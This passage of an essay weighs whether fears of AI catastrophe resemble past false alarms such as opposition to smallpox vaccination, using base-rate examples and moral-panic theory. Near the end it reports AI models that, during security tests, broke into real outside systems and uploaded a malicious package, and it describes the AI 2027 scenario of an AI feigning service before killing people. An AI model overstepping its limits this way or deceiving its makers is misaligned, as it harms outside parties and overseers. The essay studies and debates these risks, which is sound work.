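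Anslow was by then attacking AI doomers regularly in The Daily Beast. In September 2023 he accused people who had stirred up panic about social media of moving on to AI, and in November he blamed "doomerism" for the brief firing of OpenAI's chief executive. In March 2024 he criticised a report funded by the US State Department that called AI an existential threat and recommended jail for unauthorised development. The Pessimists Archive newsletter went further when it attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer to predict that AI will kill everyone. It likened him to a "doomsday cultist" and asked how late doom would have to be before he admitted his mistake.

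In later interviews Anslow has tried to explain why the pattern recurs. In *Luddite Populism*, he told Rob Tracinski that he blamed false nostalgia and what he calls the "Black Mirror fallacy", after the television series about technology going wrong. Stephen McBride's *Meet the 7 deadly cynics that kill tech* introduces Anslow's list of seven groups that hold back every new technology and now threaten the future of AI. According to Rational Optimist Podcast's *Why the AI Panic is a Lie*, Anslow thinks the hysteria is about power, not safety.

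Anslow does not dismiss every fear about AI. Introducing an earlier interview with him, *The only AI fear to take seriously*, McBride promises listeners the one fear Anslow thinks worth serious consideration, along with advice on predicting real technological risks more accurately. The written introduction does not name the fear. Anslow evidently accepts, as Andreessen does, that a fear can be justified even after many false alarms.

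### The argument in 2026

The archive was still drawing parallels with AI in October 2026, when Anslow published a piece on how a computer had upset mathematicians' idea of a proof in 1976. Anslow added, "Remind you of anything?"

Other writers now make the same kind of argument with other examples. Pitcher (2026) writes in *AI alarmism is all too human* that the tech timeline is "littered with apocalyptic warnings", and calls the current alarm a mixture of end-of-the-world hysteria and Luddism. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) collects failed predictions of doom by war in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next one to wipe out European civilisation, and in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. These predictions are closer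 to the fear of AI extinction than anything the anti-vaccinationists predicted for society, because they too concern the end of a civilisation.

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, also argues against predictions of AI doom, but he starts from the details of one prediction, *AI 2027*. In this scenario, published in April 2025, a superintelligent AI pretends to serve people and then kills them with biological weapons. Its co-author Scott Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Someone can therefore endorse the archive without arguing mainly from past panics.

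### How direct the link to vaccines is

Smallpox vaccination enters this debate mostly as part of a collection of past panics that people cite as a whole. Andreessen's examples of past panics are electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, and Ng's are electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio, but neither mentions vaccines. Andreessen told an interviewer that fear of AI had similarities to "COVID hysteria" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*), but he seems to have meant alarm about the virus, which is nearly the opposite of refusing the vaccine.

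Anslow has used similar language about vaccine fears and AI fears. In February 2023 he criticised CNN for giving airtime to the comedian Bill Maher, described as a "notorious anti-vaxxer" in the headline and a "neo-luddite" in the summary. His columns on AI doomers began seven months later. An editor may have written those labels, though, and they are not an argument that the two fears are alike.

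The economics blogger Noah Smith explicitly linked opposition to vaccines with opposition to AI in *Don't be a decel*, published on his blog Noahpinion in October 2023, the week the inventors of mRNA vaccines won the Nobel Prize. ("Decel" is short for decelerationist, someone who wants to slow technological progress.) He called opposition to Covid vaccines "a fundamentally decelerationist movement" and went on to list the campaign against solar power and "the pushback against AI". Smith accepted that some criticisms of the vaccine programme were reasonable, including objections to mandates where a vaccine did little to stop transmission. He gave fears about AI less consideration, attributing the fear of extinction to a few online "rationalists" and treating job losses as the main worry. His comparison is with opposition to Covid vaccines rather than to Jenner's smallpox vaccine.

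### The false-alarm argument

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. Put together from what they say, and made as strong as possible, it runs:

1. Important new technologies have repeatedly caused alarm, often among sincere and educated people.
2. In most of the cases that people can now check, the worst fears proved false or greatly exaggerated, and the technology did much more good than harm.
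3. The alarm comes from lasting features of human psychology, and from groups that stand to lose by the change. It would therefore arise whether or not the technology was dangerous.
4. Fears about AI resemble the earlier ones, and nobody has produced strong evidence that AI is an exception.
5. Resisting a good technology does harm of its own and can cost many lives, so unnecessary caution is not a safe default.
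6. Therefore fears about AI are probably unfounded or exaggerated, and governments should not hold AI back without strong and specific evidence of danger.

The conclusion includes the word "probably", so a few past warnings that came true would not refute it. It also does not depend on AI being harmless.

The third premise matters because the more indiscriminately people panic, the less anyone can learn from their alarm. To use invented figures, if 5 in every 100 important technologies are truly dangerous and all 100 cause alarm, hearing the alarm about one of them leaves the chance that it is dangerous at 5 percent. If all the dangerous technologies but only half of the harmless ones caused alarm, hearing it would raise the chance to nearly 10 percent.

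The example of vaccination contributes most to the fifth premise. Hundreds of people died in Gloucester after parents there stopped vaccinating, a far greater harm than a campaign against the Walkman could do by depriving people of some music. Feifer says vaccines now prevent the deaths of about 2.5 million children a year. Ng makes a milder version of this argument about AI. According to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026), a blog summary of his views, he argues that blocking data centres may harm the environment because they use power more efficiently than the company server rooms they replace, though he gives no figures for the comparison.

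Andreessen expects AI to help create new medicines and perhaps to cure all diseases, so he calls developing it "a moral obligation". If he is right about the medicines, any delay will lead to deaths that they would have prevented. Those deaths would be harder to count than the smallpox deaths in Gloucester, because nobody could say which patients a drug that did not yet exist would have saved.

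## Whether the comparison with AI fears is fair

The false-alarm argument depends mainly on its claim that the worst fears about past technologies mostly proved false. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and calls AI the latest in "a series of panics" that were all wrong. Its examples include old predictions of famine and a pundit who in 2019 expected the next pandemic to kill tens of millions of people. Covid arrived within months and killed at least 7 million, so his prediction is a poor example of a baseless panic.

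### Choosing the examples

Pessimists Archive collects fears that look foolish today, so it leaves out the early critics of asbestos and leaded petrol, who were right. The College of Physicians also correctly warned in 1807 that variolation was keeping smallpox in circulation, and Parliament eventually banned the practice. Counting that warning along with the fear of vaccination changes the tally from one false alarm out of one to one out of two.

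Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, criticised this kind of argument after someone compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. His Astral Codex Ten essay *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024) lists dangers that people feared too little until the damage was done, including tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He argues that anyone who uses past panics as a rule of thumb must first show that false alarms are more common than overlooked dangers. He says nobody has shown this, and suspects it may be impossible.

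Alexander compares the coffee argument to predicting that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. Someone looking for Russian advantages was bound to find one, so the tanks are hardly any evidence. Finding Russia ahead in an aspect of the war picked at random would be slight evidence. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had enjoyed this story as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible, but a single wrong claim of impossibility is as weak a precedent as a single mistaken panic.

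In *The doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 doubts that the old fears were mistaken. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses did help revolutionaries to organise. Some of the other examples are weaker, and the post gives no evidence for its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. But algon33 thinks these changes were worth it on balance, and a defender of the false-alarm argument could agree. Arm-to-arm vaccination could spread syphilis, yet vaccination was still an enormous benefit. Similarly, some fears about AI and jobs could come true without making AI bad overall.

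Defenders can also improve on the coffee argument. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that people actually follow a different rule, that most threats come to nothing when the person describing them stands to gain from being believed. This rule is sensible for dealing with salesmen. Another reader thought the argument worked quite well against high-status people who know little about AI, but didn't explain why Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three of the field's most eminent researchers, are worried.

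### What a builder's warning is worth

It matters who is worried, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 important technologies, or 5 percent, are gravely harmful, and that people feared all 50 of these and 90 percent of the 950 harmless ones, or 855. Of the 905 technologies that people feared, 50 are gravely harmful, or about 5.5 percent. So far the false-alarm argument is right, because learning that people in general feared a technology raises the estimated chance that it is gravely harmful only from 5 percent to about 5.5.

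Now suppose that the people who build these technologies warn about half of the harmful ones (25) and 5 percent of the harmless ones that people feared (about 43). Of the 68 technologies they warn about, 25, or about 37 percent, are gravely harmful. A warning is still more likely to be wrong than right, but a 37 percent chance of grave harm is plenty to worry about. The figure rises so much because builders are ten times as likely to warn about a harmful technology as about a harmless one.

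A defender would dispute that ratio. If builders warned about 30 percent of the harmless technologies that people feared, the figure would fall from 37 percent to about 9. Builders might give such warnings because a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world also sounds worth investing in. A defender could also point out that grave harm is much more common than extinction. If only 5 of the 1,000 technologies could cause extinction, and the original warning rates held, a builder's warning would raise the chance that a technology was one of those 5 from half a percent to about 5 percent. Nobody knows the true rates, and more examples of past fears, such as those about bicycles and coffee, will not reveal them.

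### Earlier experts who predicted the end

An investor remarked that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. In response, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who is worried about AI herself, looked for past cases in which credible experts had warned of extinction. She found no sign that experts expected trains or electricity to wipe out humanity. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after one killed a lineman in public. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that the collider was safe, whereas many AI experts are themselves worried about AI.

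She admits that her search was not exhaustive, and she excluded nuclear weapons as a separate case. Her finding does hold for vaccination. Moseley expected monsters and Wallace expected needless deaths, but neither expected human extinction.

The best reply comes from Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), who finds many expert predictions of doom since the First World War. In 1950 Szilard, by then a famous nuclear physicist, popularised the idea of a "cobalt bomb" whose fallout would stay lethal for years, and many people came to fear that a war would poison the whole planet. Nobody built one, and Landau-Taylor says that weather spreads fallout too unevenly for it to work. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. In the 1980s scientists warned that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and cause a "nuclear winter". *The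 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, by a historian of such fears, traces some earlier panics to faulty or misread science.

These are much better precedents for AI than vaccination is, and they count against treating expert alarm as proof, but they are not all false alarms. Landau-Taylor notes that smoke from oil fires in 1991 and wildfires in 2017 did not behave as the nuclear winter models predicted. This is useful evidence, but only a nuclear war would fully test those models. He also lists pollution among the failed prophecies, while explaining that wealthy countries required industry to clean up in the 1970s. That prediction failed partly because people acted on the warning.

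The "millennium bug" raises the same difficulty. Many people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 because their software stored years as two digits. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, count it among exaggerated fears because it caused only minor, scattered problems. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that programmers had spent more than a decade fixing it. But one commenter on Astral Codex Ten recalled that about half of small businesses had done nothing and were still fine. Another wondered whether those businesses had bought software that the vendor had already fixed.

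Any record of warnings about human extinction could also contain only false alarms, because no one would survive to record a warning that came true.

### Calling it a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea of a moral panic in a 1972 study of the British reaction to mods and rockers, two youth groups of the 1960s. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, lists five criteria that Goode and Ben-Yehuda later proposed. In a moral panic, people worry about some conduct or event (concern), treat those responsible as villains (hostility), broadly agree about the threat (consensus) and exaggerate it (disproportionality), and the alarm comes and goes suddenly (volatility). Garland adds that people see the problem as a symptom of moral decline.

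British opposition to vaccination fits these criteria badly. There was hostility, as when the Leicester marchers hanged Jenner in effigy, and the stories of ox-faced children were absurd exaggerations. But doctors and officials mostly supported vaccination, so there was no consensus against it, and opponents campaigned against compulsion for half a century, which is too long to count as volatile. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow that a panic may affect only one part of society, which weakens the objection about consensus but not the one about volatility.

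Anyone who wants to dismiss fears about AI must show that they are disproportionate, which is the hardest criterion to establish because it requires knowing how large the danger is. Garland thinks disputes about proportion are often intractable when the threat is only potential. He describes how Philip Jenkins, who wrote several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the alarm about child pornography on the internet but concluded that the problem was real and that people had neglected it. *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) reports a stronger view from the sociologist Sheldon Ungar, who argues that nobody can call fear of a future risk exaggerated because nobody can yet check whether it is.

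Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, argues that people can measure how disproportionate a fear is, and tests this on LSD in the 1960s. A New Jersey official called the drug more dangerous than the Vietnam War. Newspapers falsely reported that six young men had gone blind from staring at the sun on LSD. A 1967 study linked the drug to chromosome damage, but other researchers refuted it in 1971. Goode also lists clues that a panic may be under way, such as false atrocity stories, rare outcomes presented as typical, and words like "plague" and "scourge".

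Rowley's ox-faced boy would qualify as a false atrocity story. But these clues are mainly signs of bad reporting, and people can report a real danger badly. Richard Gibbs probably exaggerated when he spoke of hundreds of vaccine poisonings, but some people did catch syphilis from the lancet. Goode himself says that something can be harmful even when the fear of it is disproportionate. He could be confident about LSD because researchers had studied its effects for decades. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligent AI, so anyone who calls the fear of it a moral panic is assuming that the risk is small.

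### Vaccination and AI compared

Many of the people worried about AI help build it, whereas the loudest early opponents of vaccination were its competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on making AI systems behave as people intend. According to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk.

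The closest Victorian equivalent is the surgeon Jonathan Hutchinson, who reported from within the medical profession that arm-to-arm vaccination had spread syphilis. He was right, and the remedy was to continue vaccinating with lymph from calves instead of people.

Experts can also be wrong, as Wallace, one of the greatest naturalists of his century, and Crookshank, a professor of bacteriology, were about vaccination. Experts on AI disagree among themselves. Andrew Ng expects the alarm to die down, and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, has compared it to the fear of coffee. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor argues that collecting researchers' guesses about when superhuman AI will arrive does not help predict when it will. Hubinger's 10 percent is likewise a personal judgement rather than a measurement, though it is good evidence that someone who knows the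 technology well takes the danger seriously.

The feared harms are very different in scale. Parents feared that a vaccine would kill or disfigure their child. When vaccination went wrong, doctors could learn from it, as they did when they found that protection faded and started revaccinating people. Some fears about AI are of human extinction, which nobody would survive to learn from. This is a reason to take even a modest chance of extinction seriously, but it does not make extinction more likely. Alexander accepts that multiplying a small chance by the size of an enormous disaster becomes unreliable at some point, and says that nobody has a good theory of where that point is.

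Vaccination was also much easier to test. Jenner's contemporaries could inoculate a vaccinated patient with smallpox and see whether the disease followed, and within a decade the College of Surgeons had surveyed its members' results. Predictions of AI doom have no such test. Landau-Taylor complains that careful forecasters speak only of possible scenarios, so events never prove them wrong. Some forecasters do give dates, however. When *AI 2027* was published, its team's median estimates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2032. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it will be fair to say that people like her cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years.

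Critics have long complained that the alarm has no evidence behind it. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* said this of the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes a similar criticism of *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There is more evidence now. In September 2026 Anthropic published "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", about four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found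 no attempt at concealment.

This is far less serious than extinction, and it began with a human mistake. But it supports one of the worried researchers' claims, that a capable system may continue a task past the limits its makers intended.

Vaccination removed a danger everyone could see, so doctors could compare the risk of the vaccine with the risk of going without it. AI may help cure many diseases, but nobody can yet make that comparison, because both the benefits and the worst harms are still forecasts.

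The law compelled Victorian parents to have their children vaccinated, and many objected mainly to the compulsion. No law compels people to use AI, but avoiding it would not protect them from a catastrophe it caused. The argument for restraining AI is therefore similar to Lyon Playfair's defence of compulsory vaccination, which held that Parliament may limit liberty where people cannot protect themselves. The compulsion would apply to AI developers, and some of them object to it much as the Victorian parents did.

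### Where the comparison holds

Some fear of AI does resemble Moseley's horror at mixing humans with cattle. Artificial creatures were already turning on their makers in the 1920 play *R.U.R.* In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes about AI as though he were lying in the dark, watching a pile of clothes on a chair begin to move. He was uneasy because, in tests, a new model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. That test result deserves attention, but his fear is no better as evidence than Moseley's horror was.

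People also rely on anecdotes in both cases. Nye blamed the vaccine because two of his children died after vaccination. Anthropic investigated its four incidents far more carefully than anyone investigated those deaths, but we can't calculate a rate from four incidents without knowing how many tests passed without trouble. The surgeons of 1807 at least tried to count both the failures and the patients.

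Both disputes also involve distrust of people who profit. Rowley attacked vaccination while advertising his own method of variolation. Hastings-Woodhouse gives a similar example from the 1880s, when Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, arranged public electrocutions of animals to frighten people away from his rival's alternating current. AI companies, unusually, warn people about their own products. Sceptics suspect them of seeking attention and investment or, as Andreessen does, of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. These suspicions may be fair, but they do not show whether the warnings are true.

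The harm caused by delay is the most serious part of the comparison. If AI leads to new medicines, slowing it down could lead to avoidable deaths, just as neglecting vaccination did in Gloucester. The number of deaths would depend on how long the delay lasted and whether anyone used the time to make AI safer. A delay can at least be ended, as it was in Gloucester, where the guardians changed their minds during the epidemic. This was too late for many of the people who died, but in time to protect much of the city.
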